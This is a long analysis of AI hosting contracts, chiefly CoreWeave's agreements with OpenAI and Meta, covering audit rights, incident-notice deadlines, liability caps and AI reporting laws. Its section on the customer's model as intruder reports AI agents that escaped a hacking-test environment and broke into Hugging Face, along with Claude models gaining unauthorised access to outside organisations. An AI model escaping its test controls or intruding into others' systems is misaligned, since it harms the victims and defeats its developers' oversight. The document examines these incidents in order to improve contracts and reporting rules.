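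OpenAI could learn much more from testing CoreWeave's systems than from a SOC 2 report, since its testers could try to reach the management controllers from a rented server. But the published terms set no deadline for CoreWeave to repair what the testers find. OpenAI also agrees not to decompile or reverse engineer CoreWeave's systems, subject to exceptions that CoreWeave has partly blacked out. Unless an exception applies, OpenAI might breach the contract by taking apart a controller's firmware to look for a hidden program.

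CoreWeave also defines its systems to include equipment that its subcontractors use to provide the service. The testing rules between CoreWeave and OpenAI therefore cover some of a landlord's equipment, but the landlord did not sign the contract and could treat an unannounced test as a break-in.

CoreWeave and OpenAI agreed that terms in a security questionnaire or in a customer's process for approving suppliers would not bind them. If CoreWeave answered in a questionnaire before signing that two guards patrol every hall, that answer would not become a term of the contract. OpenAI would need to put the requirement in the security exhibit or an order form.

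### CoreWeave's contract with Meta

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta is older, with signatures dated 8 and 10 December 2023. CoreWeave must protect Meta's data to the standard of industry practice, including encryption in storage and in transit. It must also follow the security standards in an exhibit and not "materially decrease" the security of the service. Meta can ask for additional features, but CoreWeave may decline, so Meta has a weaker claim to stricter security than OpenAI does.

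The published body of the contract gives Meta, the customer, no right to test the service. Meta may not compromise the integrity of the service or upload malicious code without CoreWeave's written approval, and a realistic penetration test could easily involve either.

Meta has a better remedy if CoreWeave will not answer questions. Meta can make reasonable requests from time to time for information on CoreWeave's privacy and security practices. If CoreWeave does not reasonably cooperate, Meta may limit, suspend or end CoreWeave's access to its data, or take other action reasonably necessary to protect that data. Meta can do the same if it reasonably decides that CoreWeave has broken the contract. It does not have to go to court first or show that there was a security breach.

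The remedy is hard to use because the data is on CoreWeave's machines. Meta would have to delete the data, move it or withhold the decryption keys. A customer that runs its own key service could withhold the keys within minutes, but the servers would then be idle. Meta might have to keep paying for them, because the contract does not suspend its fees in this situation and a separate term forbids it to withhold or offset money it owes.

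Meta's contract is also clearer about subcontractors. CoreWeave needs Meta's written approval to use one, and must ensure that the subcontractor expressly agrees to all the obligations that apply to it. In the OpenAI contract, CoreWeave needs approval to subcontract the main parts of the service to an outside company, and it warrants that its subcontractors will follow the Security Standards. The published terms do not require those subcontractors to accept these duties in writing. OpenAI can hold CoreWeave responsible for a landlord's failure. In both contracts, the subcontractor terms give the customer no inspection rights beyond those CoreWeave itself has granted.

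### What the published terms leave open

Neither contract's published body contains a general audit clause, but OpenAI and Meta may still have the right to audit CoreWeave. The security exhibits would be a natural place for such a clause, but CoreWeave listed them only by title and left their text out of both filings. An order form could also contain one.

Other sections of CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI refer to the exhibit for rules on suspending the service at OpenAI's request and on deleting OpenAI's data, so the exhibit contains more than a list of technical controls. The confidentiality section also covers information that a party obtains "through inspection or observation". These details make an audit clause somewhat more likely, but the confidentiality wording is common and may not be significant.

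An audit clause in an exhibit would also override conflicting terms in the body of OpenAI's contract, but not in the body of Meta's. Restrictions in the body of Meta's contract might therefore override a right to run tests granted in an exhibit, unless the parties had written that right into an order form, which prevails in both contracts.

OpenAI has another contract with CoreWeave besides the May 2025 agreement. Boardroom Alpha, an investment-research company, reposted a CoreWeave loan document that refers to a master agreement with OpenAI dated 7 March 2025 and later amended. Most other AI hosting deals are public only in outline. For example, the summaries of Anthropic's prospectus give prices and grounds for ending the contract but no audit terms. Two contracts with one host are therefore weak evidence of industry practice.

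### What OpenAI asks of its own suppliers

OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) sets fuller audit terms for companies that provide it with services such as consulting. These suppliers must obtain independent assessments, such as a SOC 2 Type 2 report, and provide them on request. They must also hire outside testers and normally fix critical faults within 15 days, high-severity ones within 30 and moderate ones within 90.

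OpenAI or its chosen auditor may review a supplier's documents, evidence and facilities on reasonable notice, during the contract and for a year afterwards. A supplier that discovers a gap in its own compliance must tell OpenAI and get OpenAI's approval for a plan to fix it. The supplier must also warn OpenAI before making any material change that could weaken its controls. A cloud host with a similar duty might have to tell a developer before moving the developer's model into an untested building.

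| | CoreWeave for OpenAI, published body | CoreWeave for Meta, published body | Google's standard addendum | OpenAI's terms for service suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | No express duty to provide them | No express duty to provide them | Available for review | On request |
| Questions | Information on security standards | Information on security practices | Extra assistance if privacy law requires it | Questionnaires and evidence |
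| Visits | None | None | Only if privacy law requires them | On reasonable notice |
| Testing | By the customer | None without approval | None in the audit terms | By outside testers whom the supplier hires |
| Deadline for repairs | None | None | None | 15, 30 or 90 days for test findings |

Large clouds also hold their suppliers to stricter terms than they accept from their customers. Microsoft (2024) requires its suppliers to declare each year whether they comply with its data protection requirements. Any subcontractor a supplier uses must accept terms at least as protective of Microsoft and agree that Microsoft is an intended beneficiary of them. That would normally let Microsoft enforce the terms itself, whereas it is unclear whether OpenAI or Meta could do the same against CoreWeave's landlords.

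Bargaining power probably explains much of this difference. OpenAI can replace a consultancy that refuses a visit, whereas a developer short of chips may accept whatever audit terms a host offers. But a consultancy's terms from June 2026 cannot show what OpenAI obtained from a host in May 2025.

### Hosts' objections

Hosts argue that inspections could expose other tenants' secrets. An OpenAI engineer walking through a shared building might see how many servers Meta has there and what equipment it uses. This is a good reason to restrict visitors, but a weak one for excluding them from a hall that only one developer uses. In shared areas, an independent auditor can examine the controls and tell the customer only what affects its own security.

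The case against individual customer audits is stronger for a general cloud than for a host with few tenants per site. If a general cloud gave each of 5,000 business customers a two-day visit every year, it would have about 40 groups on site every working day, so pooled audits and shared reports make sense there. But Amazon's Rainier campus serves only Anthropic, and a specialist cloud may have one tenant per building. A thorough audit costing $1 million would also add only about 0.06% to Anthropic's contract with Volta, which is worth about $1.7 billion a year.

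The more serious objection is that audits create new risks. An auditor's notes may contain network maps and a list of unrepaired faults, which would help a thief. Visitors might include a spy, and a clumsy penetration test could take down other customers' services. The host can avoid some of this risk by keeping sensitive documents in a reading room, vetting and escorting visitors, and limiting intrusive tests to equipment that serves one tenant. A few escorted auditors also add little to the risk from the hundreds of staff and contractors who may already work at a large site. But a host is right to refuse to let each tenant run uncoordinated penetration tests on a shared system.

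### A model clause

The following clause is meant for a developer that rents whole halls from a specialist cloud. "Weights" means the developer's model weights.

> (1) Once a year and after any trigger event, the Customer may examine the controls, records and premises that affect the security of the Weights, including at sites opened after signing. (2) The trigger events are a security incident, a qualified or adverse opinion on the Host's controls, and a plan to place the Weights at a new site. (3) The Customer shall give 20 working days' notice of a yearly audit, and 48 hours' notice of a visit limited to its own halls or an audit after a trigger event. (4) The Customer may send its own staff or an independent auditor. The Host may reject a person only for a conflict of interest or a failed background check, and shall give its reasons in writing within 24 hours. (5) The Customer may test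 equipment dedicated to it and analyse that equipment's firmware, under a plan that the Host shall not unreasonably refuse. (6) The Customer shall keep the findings confidential but may show them to its regulators. (7) The Customer shall pay for each audit unless it reveals a material breach of the Host's security duties. (8) The Host shall repair critical faults within 15 days, serious faults within 30 days and other faults within 90 days, and shall let the Customer verify each repair. (9) Before placing the Weights at any site, the Host shall obtain equivalent rights for the Customer from each landlord and subcontractor there. (10) If the Host refuses an audit or misses a deadline for a critical fault, the Customer may withdraw the Weights and stop paying for the affected capacity until the Host complies.

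Items 2 and 9 let the developer inspect the new building before the weights arrive and require the host to settle access with the landlord while the developer can still refuse to move in. If the host has already signed a 15-year lease, the landlord may be unwilling to reopen it, so the developer should ask to see the lease terms before signing the hosting contract.

Item 4 allows competitors' employees to act as auditors, because every frontier developer may count as a competitor of a host such as Google or SpaceX. Such a host could reasonably insist that the developer send only an independent auditor to shared areas. Item 5 removes the doubt that the OpenAI contract leaves about reverse engineering, but the host may also need permission from the server's manufacturer, which usually owns the firmware.

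The deadlines in item 8 come from OpenAI's terms for its own suppliers. They suit software fixes better than building work, since a host can't add a second locked door to every route in 15 days. For physical faults, the parties could accept a temporary measure, such as an extra guard, until the host finishes the work. Fifteen days is also a long time to leave a known vulnerability open to attackers, so the developer may prefer to withdraw its weights until the repair is done.

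Hosts would resist item 10 most strongly. It goes further than Meta's remedy because it also stops payments, which specialist clouds borrow heavily against. OpenAI allows CoreWeave to reveal the contract's existence to lenders it needs to provide the service. A lender might refuse to finance a data centre if one disputed audit could cut off the income. As a compromise, the developer could pay the disputed fees into escrow until an independent expert decides whether the host has complied.

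## Incident notice and liability in hosting contracts

Between audits, a developer that rents its machines may learn of a break-in only if the host reports it, because the door logs, management network and many of the alarms belong to the host. Hosting contracts therefore require the host to notify the customer of a security incident, as the contract defines it, and set out who pays for the damage. The published versions of CoreWeave's agreements with OpenAI and Meta cover both subjects, but CoreWeave redacted the most important numbers.

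### What counts as an incident

Under CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, a security incident occurs when one side's confidential information is lost or misplaced, when an unauthorised party obtains it, or when an unauthorised party gets into a subcontractor's facilities associated with OpenAI's confidential information. The equivalent definition in CoreWeave's contract with Meta covers any unauthorised or accidental loss, destruction, use or disclosure of confidential information, or access to it. It also covers a failure of the safeguards around that information, but apparently only if the failure amounts to a breach or incident under privacy and security laws.

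The definitions give different answers in several hard cases.

| Event | OpenAI contract | Meta contract |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker copies the weights | Yes, if the weights are confidential information | Yes |
| A hacker alters the weights and copies nothing | Probably, because the hacker had to gain access | Yes |
| A technician who is allowed to handle the disks alters the weights | Doubtful, because the technician had authority to be there | Probably, as unauthorised use |
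| A burglar enters a landlord's hall and touches nothing | Yes | Only if privacy or security law treats it as a breach |
| A burglar enters a hall that CoreWeave owns and touches nothing | Apparently not | Same as above |
| An intruder reaches the host's management network but has not yet read any customer's data | Apparently not | Same as above |
| A power cut stops the servers | No | No |

The intruder in the management network is the most worrying case. That person may be close to reaching the weights, and the developer could still withdraw its decryption keys if it knew. But under either definition, CoreWeave could argue that it has nothing to report yet. The unpublished security exhibits may require notice in this case.

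OpenAI's definition also depends on whether model weights are "confidential information", which the contract describes as material that one side discloses to the other or that the other obtains by inspection. Meta's contract expressly includes everything the customer stores on the service. OpenAI's does not, so CoreWeave could argue that uploading encrypted weights discloses nothing. That argument is rather weak, because a later term treats a leak of OpenAI's stored data as a possible breach of confidentiality. Adding a sentence that names the weights as confidential, whether or not the host can read them, would remove the ambiguity.

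OpenAI's definition covers incidents "irrespective of cause", but it also excludes any loss that the owner of the information caused by breaking the contract. If a thief used a password that OpenAI had protected badly, CoreWeave might have no duty under this definition to report the theft, even if only CoreWeave had noticed it. Fault should affect who pays, not whether the theft is reported, and nobody can judge it reliably in the first hours.

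A developer would do better with a definition that covers any actual or reasonably suspected access to, or copying, alteration or loss of, the weights, and any intrusion into a place or system from which someone could do these things. This definition would also improve the model audit clause in the previous section, under which a security incident triggers an extra audit.

### When the clock starts

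Suppose a thief enters the host's network on 1 March. An alarm flags an odd login on 20 March, an engineer becomes reasonably sure of a break-in on 21 March, and outside investigators confirm it on 4 April. A 72-hour notice deadline would expire on 4 March if it ran from the occurrence, on 23 March if it ran from the first suspicion, on 24 March if it ran from awareness, and on 7 April if it ran from confirmation.

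Nobody could meet the first of these deadlines, because it runs from the occurrence, which only makes sense for an event that both sides notice at once. OpenAI's contract, for example, requires a party that cannot perform because of an outside event, such as an electrical outage, to notify the other within 24 hours of its onset. A deadline that runs from confirmation is too lenient, because the host decides how quickly to investigate and may be slow to confirm bad news.

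CoreWeave must notify OpenAI after "becoming aware" of an incident and Meta after "discovery" of one. Neither contract defines these terms. Both are more naturally read as met on 21 March, when an engineer was reasonably certain, but a host could defend a later date by pointing to doubts that remained until April. The OpenAI contract also requires CoreWeave to monitor its systems for suspicious activity, but the published text does not oblige it to report mere suspicions.

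| | OpenAI contract | Meta contract |
|---|---|---|
| Host's deadline | Without undue delay; the exact limit is blacked out | Immediately; the outer limit is blacked out, and a shorter limit in privacy law prevails |
| Customer's deadline | 72 hours at most, after becoming aware | Promptly; immediately for unauthorised access to its account |
| Content of the host's notice | Nature of the incident, steps taken, steps recommended | The same, plus the resources affected and a contact point |
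| Evidence | Host must preserve all related records | No express duty in the published body |
| Cooperation | Full cooperation, and a plan to prevent a repeat | Information and help that Meta needs to comply with privacy and data-security laws |
| Telling others | General confidentiality terms | Nobody without Meta's approval, unless the law requires it |

OpenAI's own 72-hour limit gives a rough idea of what the companies thought practical, but CoreWeave may have accepted a much shorter one. Under both contracts, an emailed notice from CoreWeave counts as received 24 hours after it is sent. That rule is harmless for invoices but poorly suited to a theft in progress, so a developer should ask for a telephone call to a named person on duty day and night.

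### Evidence and who may tell others

Meta's contract allows CoreWeave to send notice in stages, starting with the facts it has and adding the rest without undue delay. This is sensible because a host that waits until it can describe the whole incident will report late. The notice to Meta must also identify the affected resources, so Meta would normally learn which servers the intruder reached. But neither contract expressly requires CoreWeave to state when the intruder could first have reached the weights, or whether the intruder could have altered them as well as copied them.

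The duty to preserve records in the OpenAI contract matters because hosts often repair a compromised server by wiping it, which may remove both the intruder's program and the only proof of what it did. The duty is also hard to reconcile with the "zero retention" policy that CoreWeave must apply to OpenAI's stored data, so engineers need to know in advance which rule prevails during an investigation. And it doesn't help if the host deleted the logs before anyone noticed the intruder. A host that keeps door and network logs for 90 days will have none left from a break-in six months ago, so a developer should set a minimum retention period in the contract.

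Meta has unusually strict control over what others learn about an incident. Its contract bars CoreWeave from making any statement about an incident to third parties, explicitly including the media, vendors and regulators, unless data-protection or security law requires it or Meta approves in writing. If the law requires a statement, CoreWeave must normally give Meta a copy. Meta has good reasons for these limits, since a host's early account may be wrong and a public statement could warn the intruder that investigators are watching.

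But the rule could harm other tenants. If an intruder enters a management network that serves several customers, CoreWeave could warn OpenAI about the danger to its data, but might need Meta's approval to explain that the intruder had come through Meta's servers. The rule also prevents the host from voluntarily reporting to the government. It would be safer to let the host share technical details, such as the intruder's methods and network addresses, as long as it does not identify the customer.

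Hosts may also stay silent to avoid being sued. A 2015 US law protects companies from some liability when they share signs of an attack with the government or each other. It lapsed in September 2025, and the Atlantic Council notes that Congress then extended it only through September 2026. The Council also found no mechanism for identifying flaws that several clouds share, so a warning from one host may never reach other hosts.

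### The legal clocks

Laws also set deadlines for reporting incidents to governments, and hosting contracts cannot extend those deadlines. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) dates from 2022, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has not yet brought its rule into force. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026 and that it was still under review on 11 November. For now, federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, which encourages other organisations to do so voluntarily. CoreWeave would probably need Meta's approval to make a voluntary report.

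| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Does a theft of weights that injures nobody count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 directive | Cloud and data-centre companies, among others | Early warning within 24 hours of awareness, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report a month later | Probably, if the incident is serious enough |
| GDPR | The organisation responsible for the personal data | 72 hours from awareness | Only if it puts personal data at risk |
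| CIRCIA (pending) | Companies in 16 critical sectors, with exceptions | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Probably, if the final rule follows the proposal |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is such a risk | Probably not |
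| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that signed it | Five days from awareness for a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes |

The GDPR also requires a host that handles personal data for a developer to notify the developer of a personal data breach "without undue delay", but it sets no deadline in hours. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for notifying the authorities from 72 hours to 96. The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

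Under California's SB 53, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury" (Mayer Brown, 2025). Stealing the weights does not by itself trigger this part of the law. That makes SB 53 a poor early-warning system, since the injury might come a year after the theft, when a warning is of little use.

A report under SB 53 need only include a few details, such as the date, the nature of the incident, and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). State officials may share reports with other parts of the state or federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The California Legislature also exempted the reports from its public-records law. These limits help keep attackers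 from learning about developers' weaknesses, but other tenants of the same host may hear nothing about an incident.

New York set a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Under the text from the New York State Senate, the period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so the developer cannot extend the deadline by postponing its formal conclusion. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the final version aligned some key definitions with California's, so a theft that injured nobody may fall outside both laws.

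Under CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024), the theft of a developer's weights from a cloud host could be the developer's own reportable incident, and the host might have to report the same intrusion separately. The draft defines a covered incident as a substantial one "experienced by" a covered company, which suggests that only the host would report an intrusion into its systems. But it also covers unauthorised access to a company's information through the compromise of a cloud provider, as JD Supra sets out.

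National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027 and apply to most companies larger than small businesses in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. These sectors include information technology, so the rule would probably cover large developers and hosts. But CISA was still considering requests for a narrower rule, and the final text was not public in mid-November.

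### Five days from alarm to notice

These deadlines interact with the notice period in the host's contract. Suppose a host takes two days after an alarm to confirm an intrusion, and its contract then allows 72 hours for notice. If the host uses all 72 hours, the developer learns of the intrusion five days after the alarm.

The developer's deadline for notifying its own regulators depends on when it counts as "aware" of the intrusion. That could be when the host tells it or, if the host's knowledge is treated as the developer's, when the host confirmed the intrusion at hour 48.

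| Length of the developer's deadline | Left at hour 120 if the developer's own knowledge counts | Left at hour 120 if the host's knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | None; it expired 48 hours ago |
| 72 hours | 72 hours | None; it expires as the notice arrives |
| 5 days | 5 days | 2 days |
| 15 days | 15 days | 12 days |

The 2017 draft guidance from the EU's privacy regulators treated an organisation as aware of a breach, in principle, once its data processor was. The final version starts the organisation's reporting clock when the processor informs it. New York's wording about the developer "learning facts" also fits a clock that starts when the developer itself learns of the incident, as does CIRCIA's wording. Cleary Gottlieb (2024) summarises the CIRCIA duty as reporting within 72 hours of "forming a reasonable belief", and a developer can hardly form that belief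 before it hears of the intrusion.

The second reading is still a risk. Courts sometimes treat a company as knowing what its agents know, although CoreWeave and OpenAI expressly agreed that neither is the other's agent. A regulator might also decide that a developer that accepted a five-day delay in its contract was partly to blame for not knowing. On bare metal, the developer's own logs may have contained clues, which could start its clock regardless of what the host did.

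A chain of suppliers lengthens the delay. If the landlord detects the intrusion and follows the same timetable, the cloud provider learns of it at hour 120. If the cloud provider then takes its own 72 hours to give notice, the developer learns of it at hour 192, eight days after the alarm.

Prompt notice may come too late to stop the first theft, but it would let the developer change its keys before a second one and compare the running weights with the approved fingerprint. If the intruder has altered the model and notice takes five days, the altered version could be served to the public throughout that time.

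A two-stage clause would remove most of the delay by requiring the host to send a provisional notice within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion and a fuller one within 72. In the example, if the alarm were grounds for such a suspicion, the developer would receive notice by hour 24 instead of hour 120. Even if a regulator started the developer's 72-hour period at the alarm, the developer would have 48 hours left.

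Hosts object that large networks produce many false alarms and that customers would soon ignore the warnings. This is a fair objection to reporting every odd login, but it is weaker if early notice covers only systems through which an intruder could reach the weights. Some developers may also hesitate, because a provisional notice could start their own legal deadlines before they know much. Facing those deadlines early is still better than not knowing about an intruder who is still active. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) advises companies to review their vendor arrangements now so that they can get the information they need in time.

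### Who pays for stolen weights

A developer can recover money from its host in two main ways: damages for its own losses if the host broke the contract, and an indemnity, which is the host's promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against the developer. A liability cap limits what the host owes, and many contracts also exclude whole kinds of loss, such as lost revenue.

CoreWeave's broad indemnity to OpenAI covers third-party claims over a security incident to the extent that CoreWeave's breach of its security standards caused it. If OpenAI's own poor security contributed, each company bears its share of the liability. CoreWeave's indemnity to Meta covers only claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property or contractual rights, so it would not normally help Meta if its users sued over stolen conversations.

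Both contracts have a general cap on liability and a separate cap for security breaches. CoreWeave redacted all four amounts. Lawyers usually negotiate a separate cap to set a higher limit for data losses, but the published text does not show whether CoreWeave's separate caps are higher.

To see how the terms work, suppose a thief copies a developer's weights and some users' conversations from a rented server. The developer spends $30 million investigating and moving to new machines. It also pays $150 million, with the host's approval, to settle users' claims, and loses $1 billion in revenue because the thief sells cheap access to the model. The cap for security breaches is $100 million. These figures are invented.

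| How a court classifies the theft | Recovery on OpenAI's terms | Recovery on Meta's terms |
|---|---|---|
| The host broke no duty | Nothing | Nothing |
| Breach of security duties only | $100 million, because the cap cuts off a claim for $180 million | $30 million, or $100 million if the court counts the settlement as a direct loss |
| Breach of confidentiality | Up to $1.18 billion, with no cap | $30 million, or $180 million if the court counts the settlement as a direct loss |

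Under OpenAI's terms, classifying a breach as one of confidentiality rather than of the security standards makes a difference of more than $1 billion in this example. The caps and the exclusion of lost revenue apply to breaches of the security standards but not to breaches of confidentiality. Even for the security standards, the exclusion does not apply to third-party claims under the indemnity.

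OpenAI could reasonably argue that a theft falls under the confidentiality exemption from the contract's liability caps. CoreWeave promised to protect confidential information from access by any third party, with at least the care it gives its own most important secrets. If CoreWeave forgot to install a critical security fix and a hacker got in, it may have broken that promise as well as the security standards. The exemption appears at the start of the clause, before either cap. The contract also requires CoreWeave to treat the cost of a leak of OpenAI's data as a direct loss if a breach of confidentiality caused the leak.

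CoreWeave would reply that if every theft counted as a breach of confidentiality, the separate cap for security breaches would apply to almost nothing. Courts prefer readings that give every term some effect, so a judge might limit the confidentiality exemption to cases in which CoreWeave's own people revealed or misused the information, and apply the cap when an outsider broke in. Both readings are plausible.

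Meta and CoreWeave tried to prevent this dispute by providing in their contract that a breach of the privacy or security section "shall not constitute" a breach of the confidentiality section, so an ordinary hack falls under the security cap. A bribed technician is a harder case because both sections forbid disclosure to outsiders. Meta could argue that the technician's act independently breached the confidentiality section, and CoreWeave could reply that the provision was written to rule out that claim. Even if Meta won, the published text would lift the cap but not the exclusion of lost revenue, though an adjacent redacted sentence may change this.

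A liability cap also may not apply to wilful misconduct or gross negligence (extreme carelessness). OpenAI's contract exempts both from its cap, including when a subcontractor is at fault. The published part of Meta's contract has no such exemption, but New York law governs both contracts, and New York courts generally don't let a company limit its liability for gross negligence. The developer would still have to prove gross negligence, and one missed security update would rarely be enough.

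Meta's contract with CoreWeave protects Meta least when a thief uses Meta's own password. CoreWeave accepts no liability for data loss caused by anyone using the service through Meta's account, "whether authorized or not". OpenAI's version of the clause is fairer because CoreWeave remains liable if it broke the security standards or if its own staff or a subcontractor's staff caused the loss.

Hosts have a decent case for capping their liability. On bare-metal servers, the developer controls much of the security, and only the developer knows what its weights are worth. A host that earns a modest margin from renting servers cannot sensibly insure a model worth tens of billions of dollars, and would have to raise its prices if it tried. But the host alone controls the locks, the firmware and its own staff. A reasonable compromise would keep the cap for most failures and remove it where the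 host's staff or a landlord's staff took part in stealing the weights.

Even if a host's liability is unlimited, a customer can recover only what the host can pay. A $10 billion claim against a start-up like Volta might recover very little. Money also would not undo the theft or compensate everyone the thief later harmed.

Under both contracts, the customer can terminate if CoreWeave commits a material breach and does not cure it within a set period, the length of which CoreWeave redacted. Neither contract specifies what would count as curing a theft. CoreWeave would probably argue that fixing the vulnerability is enough, while a developer could answer that nobody can cure the loss of a secret. Listing serious incidents as grounds for immediate termination would avoid this dispute.

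After termination, CoreWeave continues OpenAI's service for a transition period and OpenAI keeps paying for it, although OpenAI can ask to shorten the minimum period. Meta would get back its prepaid fees for the unused term. If CoreWeave breaches its warranty by materially reducing the security of Meta's service, Meta's only remedies for that breach are termination and this refund.

### When the customer's model is the intruder

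Incident clauses mostly assume that the host or the customer is the victim. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which stores and shares AI models for many others. MeriTalk reported that OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities with some safety restrictions switched off. The models escaped the test environment and exploited flaws to reach Hugging Face's systems. The two companies then contained the incident.

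The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were likely responsible. A notice period that starts with awareness would therefore not have begun for OpenAI until a week after the attack ended, even though the agents were its own.

Hugging Face was both the victim and a host. Under terms like Meta's, it would have to notify any customer whose confidential information the agents had reached. Under terms like OpenAI's, the "unauthorized party" is most sensibly read as the company running the agents, but someone could object that a party must be a person or a company, and that software is neither. A definition based on unauthorised access, like Meta's, avoids this question.

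OpenAI's duties to its own host are less clear. Suppose the agents had been running on servers rented under the published CoreWeave contract. That contract requires OpenAI to notify CoreWeave within 72 hours of learning of a security incident that affects CoreWeave's services, systems or confidential information. An attack on an outsider like Hugging Face would not meet the contract's definition of an incident, because the agents would have taken neither OpenAI's nor CoreWeave's secrets. So CoreWeave might have learned from the news that its servers had been used in the attack.

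If the agents had also read CoreWeave's own confidential files, the 72 hours would have run from 20 to 23 July. If they had reached another tenant's data, CoreWeave would owe that tenant notice. If that tenant were Meta, CoreWeave could tell OpenAI what had happened only with Meta's approval or under a legal duty, even though OpenAI would be best able to stop the agents.

CoreWeave could do little on its own to stop an attack by OpenAI's model. It can suspend OpenAI's service only in a few situations, such as a court order, a regulator's binding demand, an agreed outage or unpaid bills, and believing that the model is attacking someone is not one of them. It also cannot end the contract because OpenAI used the service unlawfully. Its sole remedy for such use is OpenAI's uncapped indemnity, which protects CoreWeave's finances but leaves the victim waiting for OpenAI to act or for someone to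 obtain an injunction. CoreWeave has more freedom with Meta, whose service it can temporarily limit to protect its own network or its suppliers' networks, but this power might not cover an attack on a third party either.

OpenAI had a good commercial reason to insist on these limits, because a host that could switch off thousands of servers on suspicion alone would have great power over its customer. A narrower right would be safer for everyone, allowing the host to cut off outgoing connections from the affected servers for a few hours if it had clear evidence of an attack and could not reach the customer.

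The reporting laws also fit this case badly. Under the CIRCIA proposal, the company that experienced the intrusion reports it, so the duty would fall on Hugging Face if the rule covered it. JD Supra describes an exclusion for good-faith acts done at the specific request of a system's owner. That exclusion might excuse what the agents did inside OpenAI's test environment, but not what they did to Hugging Face, which had not asked for a test. SB 53 would require a report if loss of control of a model had caused death or bodily injury, which nobody has alleged here. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, but it is debatable whether the escape was one of them.

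The EU code of practice comes closest, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a signatory's model. OpenAI signed it, and a five-day notice period starting on 20 July would have ended on 25 July. It is less certain that the code applies to a model still in testing.

On 30 July, a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation that would examine, among other things, whether the reporting mechanisms had been adequate. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which had investigated a major intrusion into Microsoft's email service in 2023, would have been an obvious choice to lead it, but the government dissolved the board in early 2025, as the Atlantic Council recounts.

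Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents on the same day. In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic found the incidents only because it reviewed its past cybersecurity tests after learning about the OpenAI case. An incident clause that applies only once a company becomes aware of an incident would have required nothing of Anthropic until that review, however long ago the break-ins had happened.

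A hosting contract for a frontier developer should treat the developer's models as possible intruders. The developer could promise to monitor its agents' outgoing connections, and to tell the host within 24 hours of reasonably suspecting that an agent has entered any system without permission, whoever owns it. It should also promise to tell the victim directly, because the victim has no contract with the host and may not know whom to call.

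## What AI laws and developers' own policies require of the host

The AI laws passed so far do not require a host to accept an audit clause. They place security duties on the company that develops a model and hardly mention hosts that have developed none. Developers' published safety policies do not bind hosts either, because a company can bind only itself. For the most part, these laws and policies can therefore apply to a host only through its contract with the developer.

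### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk", which in practice includes frontier models, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. CoreWeave does not become the provider of an OpenAI model by running it, so OpenAI remains responsible for the infrastructure's security even when it owns none of the infrastructure.

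The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out more specific measures for developers that sign it. A signatory states which attackers its security should stop, and must include both insiders and outsiders without state backing. It then adopts the listed measures or others that achieve the same aims. Several of the listed measures concern the host's premises. The signatory should keep a register of every place that stores its weights, use attested TEEs where feasible, restrict entry to data centres, and arrange regular inspections for intruders and unauthorised devices.

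These measures go well beyond a typical SOC 2 report, but the code doesn't specify who should carry out the inspections, so a developer could rely on the host's own guards. The code also provides for security reviews, simulated attacks and rewards for reporting flaws. Outsiders take part in these, but none of them has to sign an opinion on the host. The code's independent model evaluations test what a model can do, not how well a data centre protects it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also signed the code, but it commits them to protecting their own models rather than their tenants'.

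The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and sent requests for information that month. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act directs requests for information to the provider. If the Commission asks OpenAI who can enter a rented data hall, OpenAI can give only the information that its contract lets it get from the host.

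The EU binds hosts directly through NIS2, its general cybersecurity directive. Cloud and data-centre companies must take security measures proportionate to their risks, including physical security and the security of their suppliers. National authorities can inspect the most important companies and order independent audits. However, NIS2 mainly protects services that the economy depends on. A host could comply with defences that would protect hospital records from criminals but would not stop a foreign intelligence agency from copying a frontier model.

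### American state laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to companies that have trained or begun to train a frontier model. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, which covers sabotage as well as theft. The law sets no minimum level of protection, but the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the published framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply.

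A developer's framework under SB 53 must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The law does not require developers to hire a security auditor. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that section. New York's RAISE Act likewise relies on large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

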